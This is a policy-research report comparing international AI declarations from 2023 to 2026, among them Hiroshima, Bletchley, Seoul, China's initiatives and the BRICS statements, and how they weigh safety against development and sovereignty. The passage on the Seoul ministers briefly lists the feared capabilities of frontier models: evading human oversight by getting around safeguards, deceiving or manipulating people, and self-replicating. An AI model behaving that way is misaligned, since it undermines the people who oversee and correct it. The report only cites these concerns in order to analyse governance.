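# Safety and development in international AI declarations since 2022

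## The declarations and the question of whether they diverge

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments have issued a series of joint declarations on artificial intelligence (AI). Some, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, focus first on the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Others, such as the 2025 BRICS statement, give priority to access to the technology, help for poorer countries, and each state's right to make its own rules. AI governance researchers disagree about whether the two groups of declarations conflict or express the same concerns in a different order.

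### What a declaration is, and why states bargain over one

In this report, a declaration is a joint text that states agree on but that does not legally bind them. The term includes codes of conduct, initiatives and leaders' statements, because governments use these labels loosely and none of them creates a legal duty. It excludes treaties such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. GPPi, a policy institute in Berlin, points out in its study of the negotiations that the convention imposes legal obligations on the states that ratify it.

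Most of the texts come from a handful of issuers. The government that hosts an AI summit drafts a text and invites attending governments to endorse it. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issues statements on behalf of its members, and so does BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly adopts resolutions on which every member state can vote. Sometimes one government publishes its own text and asks others to support it, as China did in 2023. Companies and civil society groups often take part in the talks, but Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiation and the implementation.

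States have several reasons to negotiate non-binding declarations. A non-binding text barely limits a government's freedom to act, so governments that would never sign the same treaty can still agree on it. Because AI changes every few months, they may also doubt that a rule they like today will suit them in two years, and they can easily revise or abandon a declaration. Once adopted, a declaration still gives states a common point to coordinate around, negotiators reuse its wording, and lawyers may cite it when they argue about what a binding rule means. Companies sometimes respond too. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) cites the AI company Anthropic, which announced in November 2023 that it supported the G7's new code of conduct and that the code would inform how it develops and deploys its models.

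In 2021, UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, held talks on a recommendation on AI ethics. Between two formal sessions, delegates spent more than 40 hours over 12 days on 108 paragraphs, to which governments had proposed over 300 amendments, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). This effort is good evidence that governments care about the wording, but it is not evidence that the wording later changes what they do.

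### Four framings

A framing is a text's account of the main problem with AI, who has to act on it and what counts as a solution. Four framings recur in the declarations, each defined below with an invented sample clause.

- In a safety framing, the main problem is harm from AI systems, above all severe harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Developers of the most capable models shall test them for dangerous abilities before release, and shall hold back any model they cannot control."
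- In a development framing, the main problem is unequal access to AI and to its benefits. The remedies are sharing, a voice for poorer states, and capacity building, which means help for countries to gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. "Countries with advanced AI industries shall help developing countries to acquire computing power and trained staff, and shall give them an equal say in the rules."
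- In a growth framing, the main aim is investment, adoption and national competitiveness, whether or not countries share the gains. "We will clear away obstacles to investment in AI and help our firms to adopt it quickly."
- In a rights framing, the main problem is AI's threat to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. "No public authority shall use an AI system to decide on a person's liberty unless a human official answers for the decision."

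Most real texts mix these, so the question is usually which one leads.

A declaration may leave out catastrophic risk (the possibility of very large harm, for example through misuse in biology or through loss of human control over AI) because its drafters are focused on growth rather than development, so the omission alone does not make it a development text. Suppose that two summits each end with a declaration that does not mention dangerous models. At the first, governments promise tax relief for data centres at home, and at the second, they promise to pay for data centres in countries that have none. Only the second declaration is a development text, because its signatories address the AI divide, the gap between countries that have AI capability and countries that lack it. A series of summits can therefore move away from safety without coming any closer to what poorer countries ask for.

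Sovereignty needs to be treated separately from development, though governments often link the two. It is a state's claim to set its own rules for AI and to be free from outside interference or dependence. A country may want foreign computing power without minding foreign rules, and rich governments claim sovereignty too. Ramich, Potemkina and Demina (2026), in *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI*, counted ten mentions of technological or digital sovereignty in two European Union (EU) strategy papers from 2025, and none in the EU documents they examined from 2018 and 2019.

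### The baseline: 2019 and 2021

Disagreement about AI principles predates ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) coded the principles in 84 sets of guidelines. Five principles appeared in more than half of them: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84. The researchers also found that issuers who named the same principle disagreed about what it meant, why it mattered, which issues and actors it concerned, and how to put it into practice. On transparency, for instance, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted to know a system's limitations or who had invested in it.

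The coding scheme grouped freedom from bias with access and distribution under "justice and fairness". A company that promised an unbiased hiring tool and an institute that wanted AI's benefits to reach everyone would both have counted as endorsing justice. A later development framing could therefore fit under a heading that nearly everybody already accepted. The scheme also placed safety under a broader heading, non-maleficence. When the issuers of 2019 wrote about harm, they mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury, which differ greatly from the main concerns of a safety framing.

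The sample was also lopsided. Issuers in the US and the UK produced 34 of the 84 documents, no African or South American country appeared except through international bodies, and the table of issuers has no entry for China. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes that Jobin and colleagues included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, which may partly explain the imbalance. Only eight documents came from intergovernmental or supranational organisations. The study is therefore a better baseline for companies and public agencies in rich countries than for states negotiating with one another.

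UNESCO's recommendation is the better baseline for states. All 193 members, including the UK and China, adopted it in November 2021, as Computer Weekly reported in *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The US was not a member at the time and followed the talks as an observer.

Countries reached unanimity only after considerable argument, much of it about sovereignty. Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data, but a large majority refused, arguing that a non-binding text does not affect national laws. The same two governments tried and failed to delete the "precedence of human rights" from another paragraph. Iran pressed for language against unilateral coercive measures, the usual diplomatic term for sanctions imposed without UN approval, but got only the phrase "including through multilateralism". Russia secured the words "on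 a voluntary basis".

Most members rejected the demands on sovereignty but accommodated the one on development, although Iran had pressed for both. Iran and several other states argued that the text had to mention the right to development, particularly for the sake of developing countries. The other members disputed where the reference belonged, and eventually agreed to cite the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development in the preamble.

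Natorski (2024), in *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, used written positions and recorded deliberations to explain how states with liberal preferences and states with sovereigntist ones reached a deal. Natorski argues that the negotiators combined different kinds of norms in one text and settled particular disputes through ambiguous wording. If so, unanimous adoption is weak evidence of agreement, and any divergence since 2023 is a return of differences that the 2021 wording had obscured.

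### The main texts, October 2023 to September 2026

The drafters of the later texts also drew on earlier work. The G7 explicitly built its code on principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, had adopted in 2019, as Christodorescu and colleagues note. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions and gives sources for many of the texts below.

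- October 2023: China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative.
- 30 October 2023: The G7 issues the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: At a summit in the UK, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU agree to the Bletchley Declaration.
- March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI and sustainable development, on a US draft.
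- 21–22 May 2024: Governments at the AI Seoul Summit issue the Seoul Declaration.
- July 2024: The General Assembly adopts a resolution on capacity building in AI, on a Chinese draft.
- August 2024: The African Union publishes its Continental AI Strategy.
- September 2024: UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact as an annex to their Pact for the Future.
- February 2025: Governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris issue a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.
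- April 2025: Governments at a summit in Kigali issue the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence.
- June 2025: G7 leaders issue a statement on AI and prosperity in Kananaskis, Canada.
- 6 July 2025: BRICS leaders issue a statement on the global governance of AI in Rio de Janeiro.
- 26 July 2025: China publishes a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
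- August 2025: The General Assembly sets up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- February 2026: Governments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi issue a declaration.
- 17 June 2026: Leaders meeting in Évian, France, include a passage on frontier AI in the G7's *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026).
- 16 July 2026: In Shanghai, 29 countries sign the agreement that founds WAICO, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).
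- 12 September 2026: BRICS leaders adopt the New Delhi Declaration, which has a passage on AI, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026).

### Three hypotheses

This record can be read as the work of two opposed camps. On this reading, rich countries that build AI want rules against its dangers, the Global South (a loose political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East) wants a share of it, and each side sees the other's priority as a distraction or worse. Guey and colleagues come close to this view when they describe a second pole forming around sovereignty and development, opposite Western-led bodies that concentrate on rights and safety, though they also call the difference over development "one of emphasis".

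In *Pragmatic Pluralism*, Turobov (2026) concludes from 327 policy documents of four international groupings, dated 2015 to 2024, that most of the world is refusing a binary choice and building a third path. The US and other rich states belong to two of the groupings, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, so the documents do not reflect only what poorer countries want.

A second hypothesis is that governments share one list of concerns but stress different items. The two main concerns can belong on one list. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, included equitable access to AI and preparation for existential risks among four aims of a single governance system. In a 2025 chapter, Natorski also finds that both the Bletchley signatories and the UN General Assembly paired the opportunities of AI with its risks. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since almost any text about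 a new technology would mention both.

The split may also be real but follow geopolitical rivalry more than wealth. Ramich and colleagues describe a contest between a liberal model, which the US and the EU promote, and a state-centred Chinese one, and they argue that all parties move towards sovereignty as tensions rise. Their evidence is keyword counts in selected documents. "Safety" drops from 25 mentions in a 2022 US document to one in a 2025 document, but the change of president and the documents' different purposes could also explain the drop.

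| Hypothesis | Expected wording | Expected signatures | Expected conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | Each camp omits or disputes the other's main concern | Few states endorse both kinds of text; the line runs between rich and poor | Each camp builds and funds institutions only for its own priority |
| One shared list | The same items nearly everywhere, in a different order and at different length | Many states endorse both kinds | The same governments pay for safety testing and for capacity building |
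| Geopolitical rivalry | Similar clauses from rival sponsors; shifts when governments or alliances change | States follow their allies, whatever their income | Rival institutions with overlapping tasks |

The first and third hypotheses are hard to tell apart from signatures alone, since either would split the signatories into separate groups. The informative cases are states whose wealth and alignment would place them in different groups, such as the United Arab Emirates, which is rich and belongs to BRICS, or a poor country with close ties to Washington. A shared list would produce overlapping signatures, but overlap is weak evidence for one, because a government that gives up nothing by signing can sign both kinds of text and mean neither. Where signatures and spending conflict, spending should count for more. The hypotheses are also not completely exclusive, since governments could agree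 on nearly every item and still refuse to sign whatever a rival has drafted.

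## What the texts that put safety first say: Bletchley, Hiroshima and Seoul

The G7's Hiroshima documents of October 2023, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 and the texts of the May 2024 Seoul summit all put safety first. If governments had split into two opposed camps, these texts would leave development out or argue against it.

The declarations' verbs matter as well as their topics, because negotiators use verbs to set how strong a promise is. Governments that "welcome" a policy approve of it without promising to do anything. When they "encourage" or "call on" someone, they want others to act, and when they "recognise" or "affirm" something, they state a belief. They say what they themselves intend to do only when they "resolve" or "commit" to do it. Even these verbs do not bind them. Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, told MPs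 a week afterwards that the declaration was "not a treaty", according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

### Hiroshima, October 2023

On 30 October 2023 the G7 issued eleven principles, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, and a longer code with the same eleven headings, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The G7's earlier draft, the *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, was meant for organisations working with "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models". The final principles and the code refer instead to "the most advanced AI systems", which brings both documents closer to a concern with frontier AI.

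The code is a list of things that developers should do:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including by red-teaming (having testers attack the system to find its faults) before release.
2. Look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release, for example by paying outsiders who report flaws.
3. Publish each significant new model's capabilities, limits and appropriate uses.
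4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
6. Invest in security, including the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against outsiders and disloyal staff.
7. Help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks.
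8. Give priority to research on reducing societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to AI systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis, global health and education.
10. Contribute to international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code's first action includes a list of risks that the principles lack. The list starts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then moves to cyberattacks, danger to health and critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Bias, breaches of privacy and threats to democratic values come next, and the last item is a chain reaction that could affect a whole city. The code therefore treats harm from AI systems as the problem, but the G7 combined a safety framing with a rights framing.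 The code uses its firmest verb for rights, since states "must" abide by their obligations under human rights law, while companies "should" test their models.

The ninth action is the only one that directs AI towards global needs. The G7 tied it to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which set targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, hunger and health. It also asked developers to support digital literacy and to work with community groups on choosing which challenges to tackle. This addresses development only thinly, because the company decides what to work on, and neither document mentions developing countries or offers any state computing power, trained staff or a say in the rules. A developer could satisfy the ninth action by building a better climate model in California.

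The verbs are slightly weaker here too. In its passages on risk assessment, security and risk research, the code says what organisations "commit" to, although governments wrote it. For the ninth action it uses only "should". The governments themselves committed only to developing proposals for monitoring whether companies follow the code.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that, compared with other AI principles, the code is unusually specific about who is responsible and what they should do. Most of this detail is in the actions on risk. Under the sixth action, for instance, the G7 suggests limiting staff access to unreleased model weights, while the ninth action includes no comparable measure that an outsider could check.

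One possible explanation is that the code was written for companies, which are not an obvious source of development aid. Hostility to poorer countries is an unlikely explanation, because G7 leaders mentioned them twice in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued the same day as the code. The leaders told ministers to consult developing and emerging economies, and hoped that safe AI would help to close digital divides.

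### Bletchley, November 2023

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with the benefits of AI, including its use for the Sustainable Development Goals. The signatories then list human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and several other issues, call all of them "critically important" and affirm that addressing them is urgent. Frontier AI first appears in the fourth paragraph, but most of the remaining text is about it.

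The signatories define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also count narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, which could include a model trained only on biological data. Clifford told MPs that the meaning of frontier AI had been contentious before the negotiations, but the agreed wording is almost the same as in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a pre-summit briefing by the host, the UK government.

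The definition contains no numerical threshold, for computing power or anything else, and "today" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, many models now in ordinary use qualify. If it means the present day, whenever that is, a model stops qualifying once better ones appear, even though it is no less dangerous than before. The signatories did not have to choose between these readings because no rule depended on the answer.

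The best-known sentence of the Bletchley Declaration warns of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models. The declaration says such harm may arise if people misuse a model or if developers fail to keep it in line with human intentions. The signatories are most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making risks such as disinformation worse. The declaration does not mention human extinction. It also gives no probability or date for a catastrophe, so a government that thought one very unlikely could still have agreed to the wording.

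The Bletchley Declaration says that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they should meet through safety testing, evaluations and other measures. It only encourages developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, and it names no authority to check on them.

Under the agenda, governments are to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop "respective risk-based policies" in their own countries. These policies include better evaluation, tools for safety testing, and more openness from companies. As a concession to sovereignty, the signatories accept that approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that occurs twice in the declaration. Two years earlier, most UNESCO members had refused requests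 from Russia and Iran for similar wording.

The Bletchley Declaration covers poorer countries' concerns in half a sentence. The signatories note the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and "welcome" development-orientated policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" and address the development gap. The declaration does not require anyone in particular to adopt these policies, and its two-part agenda does not include them.

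By contrast, the signatories use "resolve" four times:

- to work together on the broad range of AI risks
- to intensify and sustain their cooperation on frontier risks
- to support an international network of research on frontier safety
- to sustain a global dialogue and continue research on frontier safety

In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories resolve to cooperate on frontier risk but only welcome help for developing countries. They also use "welcome" for other forums' work on human rights, bias and privacy, so the verbs separate frontier AI from everything else, rather than safety from development. The language on present harms is slightly stronger than the language on the development gap, because the signatories call it urgent to address those harms.

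The practical difference is smaller than the verbs suggest. The governments resolved to talk, do research and meet again in 2024. They promised no money or specific law for frontier safety either.

### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced a short declaration by leaders, an annex on safety science and a longer statement by a larger group of ministers, all included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders recognised that "safety, innovation, and inclusivity are interrelated goals", which combines the framings of safety, growth and, in part, development. Inclusivity is broader than development, though, and the ministers used it for vulnerable groups and cultural and linguistic diversity as well as the gap between countries.

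"Interrelated" goals can support or hinder one another, but the leaders describe only how these goals support one another. In the annex, they call safety a key element of responsible innovation and hope that scientific cooperation on safety will ultimately help countries share AI's benefits equitably.

The formula gives no guidance for cases where the goals conflict. For example, a powerful model that anyone may download could give poorer countries cheap access to AI, but its maker could not take it back if it proved dangerous. Clifford had told MPs that open-source models would be among the hardest issues for international policymakers, but none of the Hiroshima, Bletchley or Seoul texts mentions such models.

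The ministers were more precise about safety than the Bletchley signatories. They referred to "severe" risks rather than catastrophic harm, and described two kinds of capability that could create them. A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or replicating itself without permission.

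The ministers then planned to define thresholds with companies, civil society and academia. The first task is to specify which capabilities could pose severe risks. Evaluators would then measure whether a model has them, taking into account how people would use it. The threshold is the point at which the risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". A model above the threshold is therefore not automatically forbidden, because its developer may have added safeguards that reduce the risk. The ministers left open how good the safeguards must be and who decides. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

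The ministers also gave governments a larger part than before, by recognising their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions. This applies to models that are "commercially or publicly available", so it appears to exclude a model that a company keeps for its own use.

Judged by verbs alone, development would seem to have overtaken safety between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In the safety section of the Seoul statement, the ministers "recognize", "affirm" and "plan", but never say that they are "committed" to anything. They use that word only for innovation and inclusivity, where they are committed to promoting AI education, including through capacity building, to narrow AI divides between and within countries.

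The strength of a commitment depends on both the verb and what follows it. The plan on thresholds has a defined product and a target date. The commitment to AI education has neither, and a government could meet it with a few training courses. The ministers recognised only "the need" for more cooperation on joint research with developing countries.

| | Hiroshima code | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul ministerial statement |
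|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Risks from the most advanced systems, from weapons to bias | Misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it | Severe risks from frontier AI, next to slow innovation and unequal benefits |
| Who has to act | Developers | Frontier developers; governments through cooperation | Developers; governments in their own jurisdictions |
| Main remedy | Testing, reporting and security | Shared science and national policies | Evaluations and thresholds; support for innovation; education and capacity building |
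| Verbs on the gravest risks | "should", "commit" (of companies) | "resolve" | "recognize", "plan" |
| Verbs on development | "should" | "welcome" | "committed", "recognize" |

None of these texts disputes the claims of poorer countries. The Hiroshima code comes closest to omitting them, and the Seoul ministers gave inclusivity its own section. This fits a shared list of priorities with safety at the top better than it fits two opposed camps, although the evidence is weak because a brief supportive mention is easy to include.

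### What critics said, and how the organisers replied

Two complaints about Bletchley often appeared together, although they concern different framings. One was that the focus on frontier AI drew attention away from the harms AI was already causing. Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to the British prime minister (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They objected to a closed event about remote risks when people were losing jobs through algorithms or facing discredited predictive policing in "the here and now".

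Some participants and governments had similar worries. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a US research group, told the summit that attention to frontier AI must not give present systems a "clean chit" (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). In a speech in London, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an old man off his healthcare plan is not "existential for him" (CSIS, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*). These critics mostly wanted the issue framed in terms of rights, and few of their examples were specifically about poor countries.

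The other complaint was about inequality between countries. In *Minding the AI Power Gap*, Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023) objected that most discussion of AI rules took place in countries with a combined 1.3 billion people, while the 6.7 billion in low- and middle-income countries received little attention. They cited a McKinsey projection that rich countries could gain up to five times as much from AI as developing ones by 2030. They proposed an alliance like Gavi, which buys and delivers vaccines for poorer countries, to provide the data, infrastructure and finance that AI requires.

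The charge of exclusion fits the G7 better than Bletchley. CSIS listed nine countries at Bletchley, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, a group of governments that promotes responsible AI). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) credits the summit for this but calls Global South representation outside governments "middling at best". Non-government participants learned of their invitations a month or less before the summit, and a British visa took three weeks on average.

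The UK government answered the complaint about present harms in its briefing before the summit, saying that it did not wish to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but that existing international processes and national policies could best deal with them. According to the transcript of Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, later called frontier AI the "missing piece of the puzzle" because no other forum had focused exclusively on it.

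They also denied that the summit had ignored such harms. Clifford said he considered bias a safety risk, and that officials had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed working class. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the same MPs that the contrast some reporting had drawn between civil society groups concerned with present-day risks and companies concerned with existential ones was "massively oversold". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records the view that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms are not mutually exclusive. Still, the critics had grounds for calling the scope narrow, because the briefing had named misuse and loss of control as the two areas of focus.

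The division of labour is a weaker reply to poorer countries. The briefing named the OECD, GPAI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process as bodies working on other risks. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* describes the G7, the OECD and GPAI as forums that exclude the Global South. This is too strong for GPAI, which India was about to chair, but most developing countries had no seat in any of them. The briefing did not name the UN in that passage, though Donelan included it in her list after the summit.

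As a more practical response, the UK, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and other partners also announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. In a UK government press release, Kenya's technology minister said that it would help ensure that developing countries "are not left behind". Clifford conceded that the summit had not settled the division between "AI takers and AI makers". He told MPs that the question of where the Global South fits in had come up a lot and remained one of the big unanswered ones.

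### The limits of close reading

A declaration is good evidence of what its signatories were willing to endorse publicly and what they put first, but it does not reliably show what each of them wanted. Clifford would not discuss the negotiations or individual contributions, and said the organisers had to keep the Bletchley text "relatively high-level". It is unclear from the wording alone whether a developing country fought for the clause on capacity building or the hosts offered it unasked.

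Omissions from a declaration are also hard to interpret. According to the chair's summary, participants at Bletchley discussed developing countries' limited access to the technology needed to build AI, access to data and computing power, and market concentration in a few firms. None of this is in the declaration, so someone who read only that text would underestimate how much delegates talked about development.

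The setting also determines much of the emphasis. The UK had invited governments to a meeting on frontier safety, so the main topic was fixed before drafting began. Hall and Ray also suspect that 27 countries can agree more easily on vague long-term risks than on disputed issues such as copyright or election disinformation. If so, catastrophic risk is prominent partly because it was easy to agree on. Comparing what a government signs in different settings is a better test of its priorities than a single declaration.

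Before the Seoul summit, Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart of* (2024) noted that states expressed the same hopes for AI in development but pursued very different strategies. China, for example, had concentrated on building digital infrastructure abroad, often by supporting Chinese companies. The Seoul ministers did not define capacity building, so a government could claim to be doing it by laying cables, training engineers or selling its own cloud services.

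## What the texts that put development and sovereignty first say: China, BRICS and Africa

None of the five main texts from China, BRICS and Africa dismisses safety as a distraction, so they don't show governments split into one camp for safety and another for development. The space they give safety varies widely, and they differ on what poorer countries lack and who has to supply it.

### China's initiative of October 2023

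Xi Jinping announced China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He was speaking at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. China is the initiative's only signatory. In the Foreign Ministry's official English version, China "would like to suggest" the contents and mostly says what countries "should" do. The firmest verb is "oppose", which occurs four times.

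Five days after the announcement, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate the initiative in the General Assembly. The request, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023), listed five agenda items for it. Two are about technology for sustainable development, and the other three are about information security, cybercrime and the convention that bans biological weapons. China therefore presented the initiative as a security document at least as much as a development one.

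Its best-known clause gives all countries equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". "Social system" covers political systems, so a country would not lose these rights by being undemocratic. Other states may not obstruct a country's AI development, but a country without computing power gains little from this unless somebody supplies some. In the last paragraph, China calls for assistance to developing countries and a stronger voice for them, but does not specify who should pay.

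China also wants AI technologies to be available to the public "under open-source terms", which would let anyone download, run and alter them. For a poor country, this may be the cheapest way to get capable AI. China goes further than the safety texts, which don't cover open models, but it makes no exception for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

China asks suppliers of AI products to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". A government that fears foreign deepfakes before an election could welcome this position. China does not define manipulation or social order, so the position could also appeal to a government that regards a foreign chatbot's answers about its leaders as interference.

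The sharpest passage opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, but it names no country. *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, by Huang, connects the passage with US export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Three months earlier, Zhang had told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs". In 2021, Iran had tried unsuccessfully to get similar language on coercive measures into UNESCO's recommendation. Few poor countries were buying advanced chips in large numbers in 2023, so the passage probably served China's interests more directly than theirs.

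The same document contains demands that would fit in a safety text. China wants a system for testing and assessing AI "based on AI risk levels", with different rules for different tiers and categories. Huang notes that these proposals are consistent with what the US, the UK and the EU had put forward. China also wants developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The word "always" makes this demand more absolute than the Bletchley passage on models that depart from human intentions. But China proposes no test for whether people are in control, and no consequence for a developer who cannot show that they are.

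### One Chinese word for safety and security

China asks countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word translated as "security", *anquan*, also means safety. English-speaking specialists usually call an AI system safe if it does not cause harm through faults or by escaping control, and secure if outsiders cannot attack or steal it. Security can also mean the stability of a state and its government.

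The slogan therefore has at least two readings. It may mean that countries should care as much about preventing harm from AI as about spreading its benefits. This would put China close to the position of the leaders in Seoul, who called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". It may also mean that economic development and the security of the state are joint priorities. The initiative supports both readings. The sentence with the slogan starts from global peace and "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a phrase from the vocabulary of relations between states. The passages on testing and human control are about safety in the engineering sense, while the one on social order is about the state.

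Huang noticed that the English version of the 2023 initiative uses "security" where earlier official statements had used "safety", and thought the change could be a sign that China was moving towards more practical policy concerns. The English version of China's July 2025 action plan uses "safety" again, eleven times, and keeps "security" mainly for data. Much of the difference between the English versions could be due to translation rather than a new Chinese interest in AI safety.

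On either reading, China does not claim to rank development first. The initiative still belongs with the development and sovereignty texts because much of it is about equal rights, assistance and non-interference, and because China uses its firmest verb mainly in those passages.

### China's action plan of July 2025

China's foreign ministry published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) during a world AI conference in Shanghai. The 13-point plan has a milder tone and drops the earlier attacks on exclusive groups and coercive measures. It instead asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to allow the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources. The word "non-sensitive" leaves every state, including the US, free to decide what is sensitive.

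Chinese experts were still making the complaint. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading, may weaken the countries that impose them, and leave less room for cooperation on safety. They led the study for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, with a writing group from Chinese institutions. The plan's wording may therefore be milder because China was inviting other governments to join in.

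The plan is more specific than the 2023 initiative about help for poorer countries. China encourages "leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure with them, set up joint laboratories, run training programmes, develop datasets and hold events where AI suppliers meet customers. This goes well beyond the Bletchley Declaration, which gave capacity building half a sentence. But China only encourages these steps, and promises no sum of money or number of laboratories. The supplier events would also help Chinese companies find buyers.

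The listed forms of help include platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. A poorer country could then rely on tests done elsewhere instead of paying for its own laboratory, so this safety measure would also build capacity. A separate point on safety repeats the idea of tiered rules and adds emergency response, shared information about threats, and systems for tracing AI services to prevent misuse.

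The plan's usual phrase is "we need to", which doesn't specify who must act. China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governance, though on the same day it proposed WAICO, a new body outside the UN. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission (China's main economic planning agency) and other departments issued a further plan on 17 July 2026. It covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power and open-source development.

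### The BRICS statements of 2025 and 2026

BRICS leaders adopted their *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The two main problems they name are that poorer countries lack infrastructure, finance and skills, and that too many bodies are making rules for AI without including everyone. They want the UN at the centre of AI governance instead, and say that fragmented governance "must be avoided at all costs".

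They also call digital sovereignty and the right to development "central", and support every country's right to set its own regulatory framework. These aims conflict with the wish to avoid fragmentation, because countries that write their own rules will write different ones. The leaders hope for interoperable standards, meaning technical rules that let systems from different countries work together. Such standards might make testing methods or data formats compatible, but they would not settle whether a government may ban a chatbot.

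The Rio statement is more specific about markets and copyright than either Chinese text. BRICS leaders want market rules that encourage competition, and technical standards that do not shut out smaller companies and developing economies. They also want poorer countries to have access to good data on fair terms. China shares this aim, and its 2025 plan proposes joint datasets and a possible global platform for sharing data. BRICS leaders also ask for copyright protection "against unauthorized AI use", fair pay for rights holders, and openness about what goes into a model and what comes out. China's 2025 plan mentions intellectual property only in a point about public services, which calls for respect for patents and software copyrights.

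Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who hosted the summit, stated the worry about concentration more bluntly. D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* quotes him as saying that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" or a tool of manipulation "in the hands of millionaires".

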